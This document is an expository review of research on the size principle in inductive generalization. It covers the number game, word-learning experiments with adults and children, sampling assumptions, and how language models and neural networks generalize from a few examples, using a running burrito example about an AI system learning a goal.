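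This difference matters a lot to someone who wants a system to learn a narrow goal. A learner that generalized as people do from 8, 80 and 48 would accept 83, even though it is odd and all three examples are even. In the burrito case, this would be like accepting something because it resembles one of the five burritos in one respect. People can often correct such a guess before acting on it, but a system that has already adopted the concept as its goal may not.

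### Language models with and without hints

Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the same game to five language models, asking the question in three ways. The first was the plain version that people had answered. The second began with two worked examples, in which the answer named a rule and then applied it to the new number. The third listed the relevant properties of every number in the question, such as "64 is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube".

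The table shows the percentage of numbers that got a yes from each model. For comparison, the figure was 24% for people and 12% for the Bayesian model.

| Language model | Plain question | With worked examples | With properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

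With the plain question, most of the models matched the smallest rule no better than random answers did. Extra examples made little difference, though GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four. GPT-3.5's 4% acceptance rate is hardly a success either, since a model that accepts four numbers in 100 accepts little beyond the examples.

With the properties listed, GPT-4o's answers closely resembled people's and matched the smallest rule better as the number of examples grew. With just the worked examples, GPT-4o was the only model whose answers to the number game showed a similar trend. The weaker models' results were inconsistent, and Mistral-7B answered yes more often with the extra help than without it.

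GPT-4o needed the list even though it could do the arithmetic. In a separate test, Padmanabhan and colleagues asked the models directly whether particular numbers had particular properties. GPT-4o scored 0.98 and Mistral-7B scored 0.38 on a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and missed members and has a maximum of 1. So GPT-4o could recognise powers of two, for example, but a plain question about the next number apparently didn't lead it to consider them as a hypothesis. The size principle can favour a narrow hypothesis only if the learner is considering it.

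The list of properties reveals much of the answer, however, because it contains exactly the properties that the researchers used to define the smallest rule. To do the same with burritos, a designer would have to think of the danger in advance and list "contains no toxin" as a property of each one. The worked examples are more encouraging, because they show the model how to look for a rule without telling it the properties of the new numbers.

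Padmanabhan and colleagues also invented a city game, in which a program produces the names of cities. If it has produced Austin, Dallas and Houston, "cities in Texas" is a better guess than "cities in the United States". The game used 500 cities that appear often on the web and 18 hypotheses, such as "capital cities", "cities in Asia" and "cities with an NFL team". Each series of examples started with one city and added others up to four, so in this game the larger sets contained the smaller ones. No people played it, so the only comparison is with the Bayesian model.

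The models did much better on direct questions about cities than on those about numbers, and even the weakest scored 0.81. Yet GPT-4o accepted 85% of the cities when given the plain question, 30% when the properties were listed, and 21% when given worked examples. The Bayesian model accepted 23%. With the properties listed, the answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B also matched the smallest hypothesis more closely as examples accumulated, a clearer trend than with numbers. However, Mistral-7B accepted slightly more cities with the properties (48%) than without them (40%). The city game therefore supports the same interpretation, that some of these models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it to form hypotheses unless the question prompted them to.

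### A model that was too narrow

Bazigaran and Sohn found the opposite problem in o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They asked it about all 255 sets and repeated each question ten times. When it had seen just one number, such as 15, 10 or 43, it usually accepted only that number. People who saw a single example also accepted some numbers near it and some that shared a rule with it. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people's were.

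MIN fitted o1-mini better than any other version of the Bayesian model, with a divergence of 0.42, although it fitted people worst. The hypothesis space includes ranges that contain just one number, so after the example 43, the smallest consistent hypothesis is "43", and a learner that ignores the prior will choose it. Removing the size principle made the fit to o1-mini worse, raising the divergence from 0.56 to 0.65. o1-mini seems to have lacked a prior that favours natural concepts over single numbers.

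The yes-or-no form of the questions might explain some of this. After one example, a learner could consider 20 or 30 other numbers possible but none of them more likely than not, so it would answer no to them all. People give different answers to the same question, so their average is graded even if each person only says yes or no. Asking one model the same question ten times doesn't produce the same variety.

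Like o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 mostly rejected everything beyond the examples. Llama-3-8B, at its least random setting, often accepted nearly every number and sometimes rejected every number. The models in these experiments therefore had no common tendency to be too broad or too narrow.

### Newer models

All of these language models are now out of date. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Its 258 psychology experiments, taken from 100 papers and converted into a common format, include Bigelow and Piantadosi's number game.

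Wu and colleagues describe one question in which the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and people had to judge whether the program was likely to produce 41. Only 18% said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes all ten times they were asked, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. They conclude that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between rules and similarity.

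But the models' answer may well be the better one. "Odd numbers" includes 41. If the concept is a range, the scale-free formula gives 41 a generalization probability of 0.85, because it is only two units beyond examples that span 24. A learner that followed the size principle and considered both kinds of hypothesis would therefore also accept 41. To reject it, the learner would need another hypothesis, such as "odd numbers that aren't prime", which fits all three examples and has about half as many members as "odd numbers". It seems unlikely that many people had this in mind. Only 11 people answered the question, so 18% means two of them.

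Wu and colleagues also chose this question because the models disagreed with people, so it doesn't represent the models' performance on the whole game. They give no separate score for the number game. Across all the text experiments, which include topics such as moral judgment and causal reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 52% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.2. The average answers of half the human participants would account for about 93% of the variation in the other half's. On this measure, newer models have improved less than their results in mathematics and programming might suggest. But the measure covers only how closely a model's answers match people's, so it doesn't show whether newer models narrow their concepts as they see more examples.

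The models' answers also vary less than people's. When Wu and colleagues repeated questions, Claude Opus showed about 10% as much variation as there was between people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and GPT-5.2 72%. A confident, uniform "yes" is therefore common in these models and isn't good evidence that only one hypothesis fits.

Narrowing may depend partly on how people use a model. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) tested small models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. They gave each model a list of four words from one category, such as birds or sports, and measured how the list changed the probability of possible next words. Words from the same category consistently gained more probability than other words. So even small models pick up what a few examples have in common when the task is to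 continue a list.

This did not test the size principle, because a model can prefer birds over non-birds after four birds just by recognizing the category. To show sensitivity to size, it would have to prefer a smaller category to a larger one when both contain all four examples, such as "songbirds" to "birds", and do so more strongly as the number of examples grew.

Lepori and colleagues also propose a mechanism, in which the model in effect averages its internal representations of the four words and then strengthens the features that generally matter when things have something in common. A simple formula based on this idea predicted fairly well how the list changed the model's internal state, even for categories they hadn't used to fit the formula. If this is right, the model doesn't compare a set of explicit hypotheses. A plain average also doesn't record how many examples went into it,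 whereas under the size principle forty birds are much more evidence than four. Lepori and colleagues always used four words in their main analysis, so their results don't show whether the models take the number of examples into account in some other way.

### Training a network to follow the principle

A neural network can learn to follow the size principle. Before Lake and colleagues trained their transformer on people's answers, they trained it on 100,000 games simulated with Tenenbaum's model. For each game, they sampled a concept from the prior, drew random examples of it and trained the network to predict which other numbers belonged. They never gave the network the likelihood formula, but its predictions for the 51 test sets correlated at 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model.

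The network learned the size principle because the simulated examples were random samples from the concept. Under this kind of sampling, small concepts produce tightly matching examples more often than large ones do, so a network that takes this into account makes better predictions. Lake and colleagues used the same kind of network for other tasks with weak sampling. They didn't have to change its design, because it learned the appropriate sampling assumption from its training data.

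This is good news for anyone who wants a cautious learner, but simulating the right games takes a lot of prior knowledge. Lake and colleagues could write down every hypothesis and list its members, but nobody can do this for all the possible meanings of "burrito". An ordinary training objective also may not reward a preference for smaller concepts.

Later training can also weaken the preference. After training on the simulated games alone, the network made much the same predictions as the Bayesian model, which favours "multiples of 6" for 66 and 78. After further training on people's answers, it leaned towards "even numbers", which has three times as many members. The further training made the network a better model of people and in this case also broadened its concept. Developers who teach a system to generalize by rewarding agreement with human judgments could get the same result, even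 if the system started with the size principle.

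## Learning a new word from three examples

Most candidate concepts in the number game were ranges of numbers or arithmetic rules. Learning a word is more like learning what counts as a burrito, because the candidates are kinds of object, with smaller kinds inside larger ones. If somebody points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, mammals or animals. Seeing three more Dalmatians called feps rules out none of these meanings, just as five wholesome burritos don't rule out "any filled tortilla", so a learner who comes to favour "Dalmatians" must be doing more than eliminating hypotheses.

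### One Dalmatian or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), the psychologist Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people do this. They asked 22 students to help a puppet, Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language and wanted certain objects. On each trial, the students saw one or three pictures with a made-up name, such as "fep", and then clicked on whichever of 24 more pictures they thought were also feps.

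The examples were either one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig). The 24 pictures always included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The students also did equivalent trials that started from a green pepper or a yellow truck.

Xu and Tenenbaum then tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with toys, using terriers instead of Dalmatians. An experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked "Is this a fep?" The table gives the percentage of other dogs and other animals that each group accepted. The figures also include the matching trials with vegetables and vehicles.

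| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The main result, in the first two rows, is that seeing two extra Dalmatians made people much less willing to call a Labrador a fep, although nobody had told them that a Labrador wasn't one. Nearly everyone still accepted the other Dalmatians, so people hadn't just become reluctant to choose anything.

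An earlier version of the experiment let children choose freely from all 24 toys, and many picked only a few. The children's acceptance of other dogs still fell from 31% to 13%. Xu and Tenenbaum (2005) had reported this difference as statistically reliable in a conference paper with the same main title.

In the experiment with ten questions, children who saw only one toy heard its name three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The difference between the groups therefore came from the number of objects, not from repetition. Random sampling implies this, because naming one Dalmatian three times is still a single draw from the feps. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of one burrito photograph count as one example.

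### A taxonomy made from similarity ratings

To apply the size principle to these results, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a set of hypotheses and a size for each one. They got both from the students, who each rated the similarity of about 400 pairs of the pictures on a scale from 1 to 9. A clustering program then joined the most similar pictures into groups, joined those groups into larger ones, and continued until it had a single tree. Almost every group in the tree became a hypothesis about what a word could mean. There were groups for Dalmatians, dogs, mammals and animals, and also one for dogs with a lot of white on them.

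The model used the average dissimilarity within a group as a measure of the group's size, because nobody knows the actual number of, say, dogs in the world. Dalmatians look more alike than animals in general do, so "Dalmatians" is a smaller hypothesis than "animals". The likelihood of n examples was 1/(dissimilarity + 0.05)<sup>n</sup>. The 0.05 kept a group of identical pictures from having a size of zero.

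The prior favoured groups that stood out clearly from the next larger group. "Dogs" got nearly six times the prior of "dogs with a lot of white". Without that difference, the size principle would have slightly favoured "dogs with a lot of white" whenever the examples fit both, because it is a little smaller.

This model narrowed after three Dalmatians, but after one Dalmatian it accepted too few other dogs. Adults normally call a Dalmatian a "dog" rather than a "Dalmatian" or an "animal", and psychologists call this middle level the basic level. Xu and Tenenbaum added a bias towards it by multiplying the priors of "dogs", "peppers" and "trucks" by ten, which raised the correlation between the model's predictions and the adults' average answers from 0.89 to 0.99. The model fitted the children's answers about as well without the bias (0.91) as with it (0.89), so people may acquire the bias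 as they learn how others use words.

A simplified calculation shows how the bias and the size principle interact. Suppose that "dogs" and "Dalmatians" are the only hypotheses, that "dogs" is four times as large, and that the bias makes it ten times as probable before any examples are seen. One Dalmatian reduces the odds in favour of "dogs" from 10:1 to 2.5:1, so the probability that the word applies to another breed is 71%. Three Dalmatians divide the original odds by 64, which lowers that probability to 14%. These figures are close to the adults' 76% and 16%.

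The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only twelve averages, and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the strength of the bias to fit them. The same students also gave the similarity ratings after the word task, and were told to consider whatever had mattered to them in that task.

Among the rival models, Weak Bayes treats three Dalmatians exactly like one. A model that learns which features go with a word has the same problem, because every Dalmatian is also a dog, so "dog" features accompany the word as often as Dalmatian features do. Tenenbaum's MIN rule gets the three-example trials right, but it excludes every other breed after a single Dalmatian.

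### Showing the examples one at a time

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected that people chose narrowly because they saw the three feps side by side, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Placing nearly identical pictures next to each other encourages people to compare them closely. Someone looking at three green peppers might notice that each has a dark patch near the stem, and then look for other peppers with the same patch. This would make people choose narrowly even if they never considered how probable the examples were.

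In their first experiment, adults saw the examples together, and acceptance of the other dogs, peppers and trucks fell from 48% after one example to 11% after three. In the second, the three examples appeared in turn for one second each, and acceptance rose from 31% after one example to 53% after three. In the third, six examples appeared in turn, and acceptance was 40% after one and 52% after six, a difference that could be due to chance.

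The third result is the hardest to reconcile with the size principle. In the simplified calculation above, six Dalmatians would divide the odds in favour of "dogs" by 4,096, so people would almost never accept other breeds. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian account applies, at most, to examples that people see close together in space and time.

However, these experiments also changed the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults always saw the single examples first, whereas the people who saw examples one after another began with the sets of three or six. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) separated the two changes in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They measured the narrowing effect in standard deviations. A positive value means people accepted more of the other dogs, peppers and trucks after one example than after three.

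| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown in turn |
|---|---|---|
| One example first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three examples first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was large when the single example came first, regardless of how the pictures were shown, but it vanished or reversed when the three examples came first. Lewis and Frank thus reproduced both earlier findings, and the order of the examples explained most of the disagreement between the two.

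Spencer and colleagues had tested for an effect of order in two supplementary experiments, which showed the pictures together but put the three-example trials first. Acceptance fell from 25% to 17% in one and from 16% to 11% in the other, much less than the drop from 48% to 11% in their main experiment. They concluded that order didn't matter, but in hindsight these results fit Lewis and Frank's explanation better than their own.

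Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth example. They then answer narrowly on the later "one-example" trial too. On this account, the size principle itself makes the effect disappear, because people apply it to more examples than the experimenters intended.

However, the effect still disappeared when the name changed. If three Dalmatians are called feps and the next is called a "dax", the next one isn't a fourth example of either word. Lewis and Frank reply that people may have ignored the names, which nobody tested them on. That is plausible, but it would mean that the task measures how people match pictures at least as much as how they learn words.

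Trial order also can't explain why acceptance was 52% after six examples shown one at a time, about the same as after three, because those trials came first. Lewis and Frank also found that people gave broader answers after seeing three examples one at a time than after seeing three together, when these trials came first. Their only explanation, which is speculative, is that the changing display left people less certain. Each of Spencer and colleagues' experiments had only about 20 participants, so a larger test is needed to check whether six examples have no more effect than three. A good test would show each group of people a different number of examples, one at a time, so that earlier trials couldn't affect anyone's answers.

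The narrowing effect is large and repeatable under the original conditions, but its cause is less certain. *Word learning as category formation* (2025) also argues that Bayesian inference isn't the only explanation. Most of these experiments compare one example with three, which tests whether people narrow a word's meaning but hardly tests whether they do so at the rate the formula gives.

### Children who know more categories

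A learner can narrow from "dogs" to "Labradors" only if it has both hypotheses, so the Bayesian model seems to imply that children will narrow more as they learn more categories. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, confirmed this implication with 1,000 simulated children. Those with more categories narrowed more on average.

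They then repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with 41 real children, using Labradors. The parents filled in a questionnaire about 30 kinds of toy, which asked, for example, whether their child would recognise a particular toy as a dog and as a Labrador. As a group, the children narrowed the word's meaning, but by much less than in the original study. Only the half who knew fewer categories narrowed it. Their acceptance of other breeds (and of other peppers and trucks) fell from 26% after one example to zero after three.

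Some children may not have noticed that the three Labradors were different toys, so in a second experiment Jenkins and colleagues put coloured tape on two of them. After three examples, the children who knew fewer categories accepted 6% of the other breeds, and the children who knew more accepted 35%. In the first experiment, the figures after one example were 26% and 25%.

This is the reverse of what the model predicts. When Jenkins and colleagues built a separate tree for each child from the parents' answers, the model's predicted narrowing correlated at about 0.82 with the child's score. Adjusting the bias towards the basic level didn't fix the mismatch. Since adults do narrow, the effect would have to weaken during childhood and then return.

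They suggest that knowledge of how words are formed might account for this. Many narrow categories have compound names, such as "sheepdog" and "delivery truck", so a child who has noticed this pattern might expect a short word like "fep" to name something broader. But that expectation should also make a child's answers broader after a single example, and the two groups hardly differed in that case.

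The evidence is fairly thin. Each figure comes from only about ten children, and the second experiment reused the first one's results for single examples. The questionnaire also relied on category names, so it could miss children who see that Labradors are a distinct kind of dog but don't know what to call them. Still, the pattern appeared in two separate groups of children who saw three examples, which suggests that a learner with more concepts may not form narrower ones. Extra knowledge can add narrow hypotheses, but it can also change how probable the learner thinks they are.

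### Broadening is a different effect

The last row of the first table shows that people also broaden a word's meaning when the examples vary. After seeing a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, they extended the word to most other animals. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) examined this shift in Lewis and Frank's data, which came from 520 different people. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people accepted 1.1% of the pictures that shared only the broadest category, such as a turtle or a horse. After three examples from across that category, they accepted 77.5%.

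Vera asked whether visual similarity could explain the change. Image-recognition networks represent each picture as a list of numbers, so one can calculate how far a new picture is from the average of the examples. In the main network, this distance hardly differed between the two conditions, at 0.89 after three examples of one narrow kind and 0.85 after three varied ones. Seven other trained networks, an untrained network and a comparison of raw pixels did not explain the change either, nor did the distances to the individual examples. Within a condition, people generally accepted fewer of the pictures that the trained networks placed further away. Distance therefore helps predict which pictures people will accept within a condition, but it does not predict how far they will extend a word.

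But any method that eliminates hypotheses would produce this result, so it doesn't support the size principle. A toucan isn't a dog, so the varied examples rule out "dogs" and "Dalmatians", and the learner broadens to something like "animals". Weak Bayes and MIN both do this. Only the fall in acceptance after extra Dalmatians tests the size principle, because these rule out no hypothesis. In Vera's figures for the broad category, acceptance does fall, from 2.6% after one example to 1.1% after three of the same narrow kind, but both numbers are too close to zero to be much evidence.

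Vera also gave the pictures to simple artificial learners built on the same networks. These learners accepted a picture if it was at least as typical of the examples as the least typical example was of the other examples. One learner accepted none of the 12 broad-category pictures after three examples of a narrow kind, but 10 of the 12 after varied examples. It accepted none of the 48 pairings of a word with a picture from the wrong category. So a rule that uses only the spread of the examples, with no taxonomy, can broaden a word's meaning about as much as people do.

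The result depended heavily on the network, though. With a different network, the same rule also accepted 10 of the 12 pictures, but it wrongly accepted 20 of the 48 pairings. After seeing three kinds of vehicle, it extended the new word to a turtle, which people did in only one of 600 sessions. Vera designed this comparison after seeing the human results and used few pictures, so it can't rank the networks reliably. But it shows that two learners can accept equally many correct cases and still differ greatly in how many incorrect ones they accept.

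Broadening matters to anyone who teaches a goal by example, because a single example can cause it. A learner needs to see several Dalmatians labelled "fep" before "dogs" becomes an improbable meaning, but if it trusts every label, one toucan labelled "fep" rules that meaning out. Similarly, if one of a thousand example burritos contained something it shouldn't, such a learner would have to discard every hypothesis that excluded that burrito.

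### Rare features in similarity judgments

Researchers can also look for the size principle without teaching anybody a concept, by asking people how similar two things are. The answers presumably depend on the features that the two things share. Each feature, such as "has wings", picks out a set of objects, as a hypothesis does. If people weight features according to the size principle, a feature that only five birds share should count four times as much as one that twenty share.

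Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested this by calculating which weights best reproduced people's similarity ratings. They began with 15 categories, such as birds, tools and clothing, for which other researchers had collected ratings and long lists of features. Rarer features did tend to have larger weights. The average correlation between a feature's weight and the number of objects that shared it (both on a logarithmic scale) was −0.43.

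The average correlation in a second collection of 17 data sets was −0.63, but many of those correlations were calculated from only a few features. The correlation of −1.00 for fish comes from two features, and any two unequal points lie exactly on a line. The pattern also appeared, more convincingly, in five sets of 120 photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network and correlations ranging from −0.32 to −0.48.

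This evidence covers more kinds of object than the word experiments do, but it is less direct. A negative correlation shows that rarer features count for more, but not that their weight is exactly proportional to their rarity. Each judgment compares one object with another, so the data don't show what happens as examples accumulate. And as Peterson and Griffiths acknowledge, Navarro and Perfors had already derived the same pattern in 2010 without assuming random sampling. In their account, people look for features whose members all resemble one another, and the features that best fit this description tend to be ones that few objects share.

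### People as a model for machines

People in the word experiments behave much as a designer would want a goal-learning system to behave. Given three similar examples, they usually exclude items outside the small category and still accept new members of it. But the order of the trials, which should be irrelevant, can remove the effect. A program that multiplies likelihoods gets the same posterior regardless of the order of the examples. Training a system to imitate people's answers could therefore make it sensitive to irrelevant details of how people saw the examples. It could also sometimes broaden the system's concepts, as happened in the number game.

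People also began the experiment with the right hypotheses. They already knew about Dalmatians, dogs and animals, so the examples only had to indicate which of these the puppet meant. The tree that Xu and Tenenbaum built from similarity ratings worked because those categories look different from one another. A similar tree made from photographs of burritos would group poisoned burritos with safe ones, and no number of examples of safe burritos could separate them. A person told about the toxin would refuse the poisoned burrito because of what they already knew about poison, not because of anything they inferred from the first three burritos.

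## When the examples are not a random sample of the category

The size principle's likelihood of 1/size<sup>n</sup> assumes that the examples all come from the true concept, that every member of it is equally likely to appear, and that each draw is independent. Someone teaching a system about burritos could easily break all three assumptions by mislabelling one example, choosing the most typical burritos, and buying them all at the nearest shop. If the learner applies the formula anyway, the goal it learns can be too narrow or too broad, depending on which assumption is false.

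### Four burritos from one shop

Suppose a quarter of all burritos are bean burritos, and the users buy four burritos, all with beans. If the draws were independent, this would favour "bean burritos" over "burritos" by a factor of 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256. But suppose all four came from a shop that sells only bean burritos. Choosing the shop guaranteed the beans, so the four burritos count as only one draw and the factor should be 4. A learner that counts them as four draws will be far too confident that a chicken burrito isn't a burrito, and its goal will be too narrow. Similarly, if 16, 8, 2 and 64 amount to a single independent draw, they favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 7, not 2,600.

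Navarro, Dry and Lee give the example of someone learning how strong beer is in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters and a Tooheys New, all at 4.6% alcohol, and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. The scale-free formula for ranges then gives a 1 in 64,000 chance that beer can be as strong as Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol. But two of the four are the same product, and all four are Australian brands that the same bars often serve. The chance rises to 1 in 40 if the four beers count as two independent draws, and if they count as only one, the formula sets no limit on how strong beer can be.

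Dependence between examples can also make a goal too broad. *Strong vs weak sampling*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that it matters whether one example makes a similar one more or less likely to follow. If users never buy the same kind of burrito twice, their purchases will vary more than random draws usually would. The scale-free formula puts the boundary further out when the examples cover a wider range, so the learner will accept too much.

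### Typical examples and extreme ones

Even independent draws can mislead a learner if some members of the concept are more likely to appear than others. Suppose a good burrito can weigh anything from 250 to 600 grams, but the users pick six convenient, ordinary ones that weigh between 380 and 400. The formula gives a 460-gram burrito a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being good. If they add six more from the same 20-gram range, the probability drops to about 1 in 4 million. More examples usually correct a concept that is too narrow, but here they strengthen the mistake. Navarro and colleagues mention European naturalists of the 17th century, who had seen many swans, all white. Seeing more swans in Europe could not have shown them that some are black, because the black ones lived in Australia.

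Extreme examples have the opposite effect. If a user shows the limits of acceptable salt by picking one burrito with 1 gram and another with 3 grams, a learner that treats them as random draws will infer that the true range probably extends further. It will give 4 grams a 0.67 probability of being acceptable, and anything up to 5 grams will be more likely than not to count. The learned goal is much too broad, even though the user chose the most informative examples available.

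A strict cutoff nearly eliminates this error. If the system accepts only items with a generalization probability above 0.99, it will go 0.02 grams past the user's limit. The same cutoff increases the error with typical examples, but a system that makes things does little harm by refusing to make a heavy burrito.

### One wrong label

If one of the examples doesn't belong to the concept, the learner's goal usually becomes too broad. Suppose the concept is "powers of two" and someone mistakenly adds 62 to the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. The likelihood of "powers of two" falls from 2,600 times that of "even numbers" to zero, so "even numbers" becomes the better hypothesis.

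The usual remedy is to allow for errors. Suppose the learner assumes that 5% of examples are mistakes, picked at random from the 100 numbers. Under "powers of two", the number 62 then has a probability of 0.05/100 instead of zero. Under "even numbers", its probability is 39 times as high. The four correct examples still favour "powers of two" by a factor of about 2,400. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, "powers of two" is therefore still about 61 times as probable after the mistake.

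This tolerance slows learning when the surprising example is genuine. If the concept is "even numbers", the learner will dismiss 62 and still slightly prefer "powers of two" after seeing 38. It will favor "even numbers" only after a third such number, which makes that concept about 25 times as probable as "powers of two". The remedy also assumes that mistakes are independent. A person who wrongly believes that a contaminated ingredient is safe will approve it every time, and the learner can't tell three repetitions of that mistake from three genuine surprises.

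### Examples that could never have turned up

Sometimes the way people collect examples rules out certain items. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people take this into account in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*. In their first experiment, 100 students imagined they were scientists on an unexplored island. They saw 20 small birds, all of which had something called plaxium blood, and judged whether other animals, from a sparrow to a lizard, would have it too. Half the students read that the scientists had time to sample only small birds. The others read that the sample included only animals that had tested positive for plaxium blood.

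The absence of other animals is informative only in the second case, because a lizard with plaxium blood could have passed the test, whereas nobody sampled any lizards in the first case. As this reasoning predicts, the students extended the property less widely when the animals had been screened for it, although both groups saw identical birds. Three further experiments found the same difference.

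To model this, Hayes and colleagues add a rule that specifies which items could have reached the learner. Only those items then count toward the size of a hypothesis. This kind of selection can also turn weak sampling into strong sampling. If someone labels a random collection of objects but throws away everything labelled "no", the remaining objects are a random sample of the concept's members, so the size principle applies.

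Restaurants don't sell burritos full of botulinum toxin, so none could have reached the users, whatever the concept was. The burritos that could have reached them are nearly the same under "any filled tortilla" as under "any filled tortilla that is safe to eat". If only those burritos count, the two hypotheses are effectively the same size, and five safe burritos favour neither. A learner that knew how restaurants work would therefore leave the "safe to eat" hypothesis at its prior probability of 0.25, instead of raising it to two thirds as in the earlier calculation.

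So in this case only the false assumption leads to the goal the designers want. They could build it in on purpose, and it would usually err on the side of caution. But the learner would exclude chicken just as readily, and the method would depend on the system never applying what it has learned about restaurants to its own examples.

People can apply such knowledge even after seeing the examples. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) told participants how someone had selected a sample, showed them the sample, and then replaced the explanation with the opposite one. Participants' judgments followed the corrected explanation. An earlier study by Ransom and colleagues had found that explanations had much less effect when they came after the examples, but it used unfamiliar material, such as small rocks from an invented planet. If an AI system could also revise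 its judgments this way, learning how its examples were selected could broaden its goal without any new examples.

### Trusting each example only partly

Navarro and colleagues propose a compromise between strong and weak sampling. The learner assumes that each example has a probability t of being a random draw from the concept, and a probability 1 − t of being an item that someone picked regardless of the concept and then labelled. With the numbers from 1 to 100, an example that fits a hypothesis has the likelihood

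t/size + (1 − t)/100

and one that doesn't fit has a likelihood of zero. Setting t to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. The table shows how strongly the examples then favour "powers of two" over "even numbers".

| Value of t | Ratio after four examples | Ratio after eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 6.8 million |
| 0.5 | 674 | 454,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 403 |
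| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A learner with a low t needs more examples to reach the same conclusion. Navarro and colleagues show that any value above zero, even 0.0001, eventually leads to the same concept as strong sampling. This is useful for a designer who is unsure how users will choose examples, because the learner can start with a low t and still learn a narrow goal.

They also suggest a simpler reading of t, as the share of the examples that count as separate draws. Four examples with t at 0.25 would then count as one draw and should give a ratio of about 7, but the formula gives 143. The formula's ratio is higher because a number picked regardless of the concept is rarely a power of two. If the concept is "powers of two", each example that fits was therefore probably a deliberate draw, even though such draws are uncommon in general. The formula gives a ratio of about 7 only when t is about 0.05.

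No fixed value of t is right for burritos from a single shop either. At t = 0.05, forty examples would favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 100 million, but forty burritos from a shop that sells only one kind still provide only as much evidence as one random draw. Partial trust works well when some unknown share of the examples are random draws, but if they all have the same bias, the model still makes the same mistake after seeing more examples. The model also doesn't allow for wrong labels, which Navarro and colleagues leave to future work.

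### How people respond to the sampling process

In the bird experiments, people were told how the examples were sampled. Other researchers have let people watch the sampling or take part in it. In a second 2007 paper, in *Developmental Science*, Xu and Tenenbaum taught people names for unfamiliar objects. In one group, a teacher who knew the word chose three objects. In the other, the teacher chose one and the learners chose two more, then heard whether they were right. The learners chose objects of the same narrow kind, so both groups saw three similar examples. According to the lecture slides, people restricted the word to that kind only when the teacher had chosen all three.

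The theory predicts this, because the objects learners choose are not random samples of the concept. In the simplified Dalmatian calculation from the word-learning experiments, three examples from a teacher reduce the probability that the word covers other breeds to 14%. If the learner chose two of the three, only the teacher's example favours the narrower meaning, and the probability stays at 71%.

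The original experiment tested just 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults, four times online and once in person. All five effects were in the original direction, but only two were statistically significant. The pooled effect, including Xu and Tenenbaum's data, was 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 originally reported for adults. In the largest repetition, with 500 people, it was 0.71. Lewis and Frank excluded about a third of their participants, for reasons such as inconsistent answers. Only people in the group that chose its own examples could be excluded for choosing the wrong kind of object, so the exclusions may have affected the two groups differently. Still, the effect seems to be real and of moderate size.

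Even infants seem to notice how an adult selects things. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), an experimenter showed babies aged about 15 months a box of blue and yellow balls, which they could see through a window. She took out three blue balls, made each one squeak, and then gave the baby a yellow ball that couldn't squeak. When most of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of the babies squeezed the yellow one, compared with only 33% when most were yellow. Three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box would be a suspicious coincidence unless the experimenter was choosing balls that squeak and only the blue ones do.

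When the experimenter took a single blue ball from the mostly yellow box, 82% of babies squeezed the yellow one, even if the experimenter had squeezed the blue ball six times. With two blue balls, 47% did. In another version, the experimenter turned the mostly yellow box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out. The babies saw the same three balls squeak, but this time 76% squeezed the yellow one, presumably because nobody had chosen the blue balls. Each of these groups had only about 15 babies, but the differences are large and follow the theory closely.

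Navarro and colleagues tested how much individual people rely on the size principle. They gave 22 students some temperatures at which a bacterium had survived, for example, and asked about other temperatures, then added more examples and asked again. When the new examples stayed within the range of the earlier ones, the average probability that people gave to values outside that range fell by only 2.3 percentage points. In a second experiment with 20 people, it fell by 3 points.

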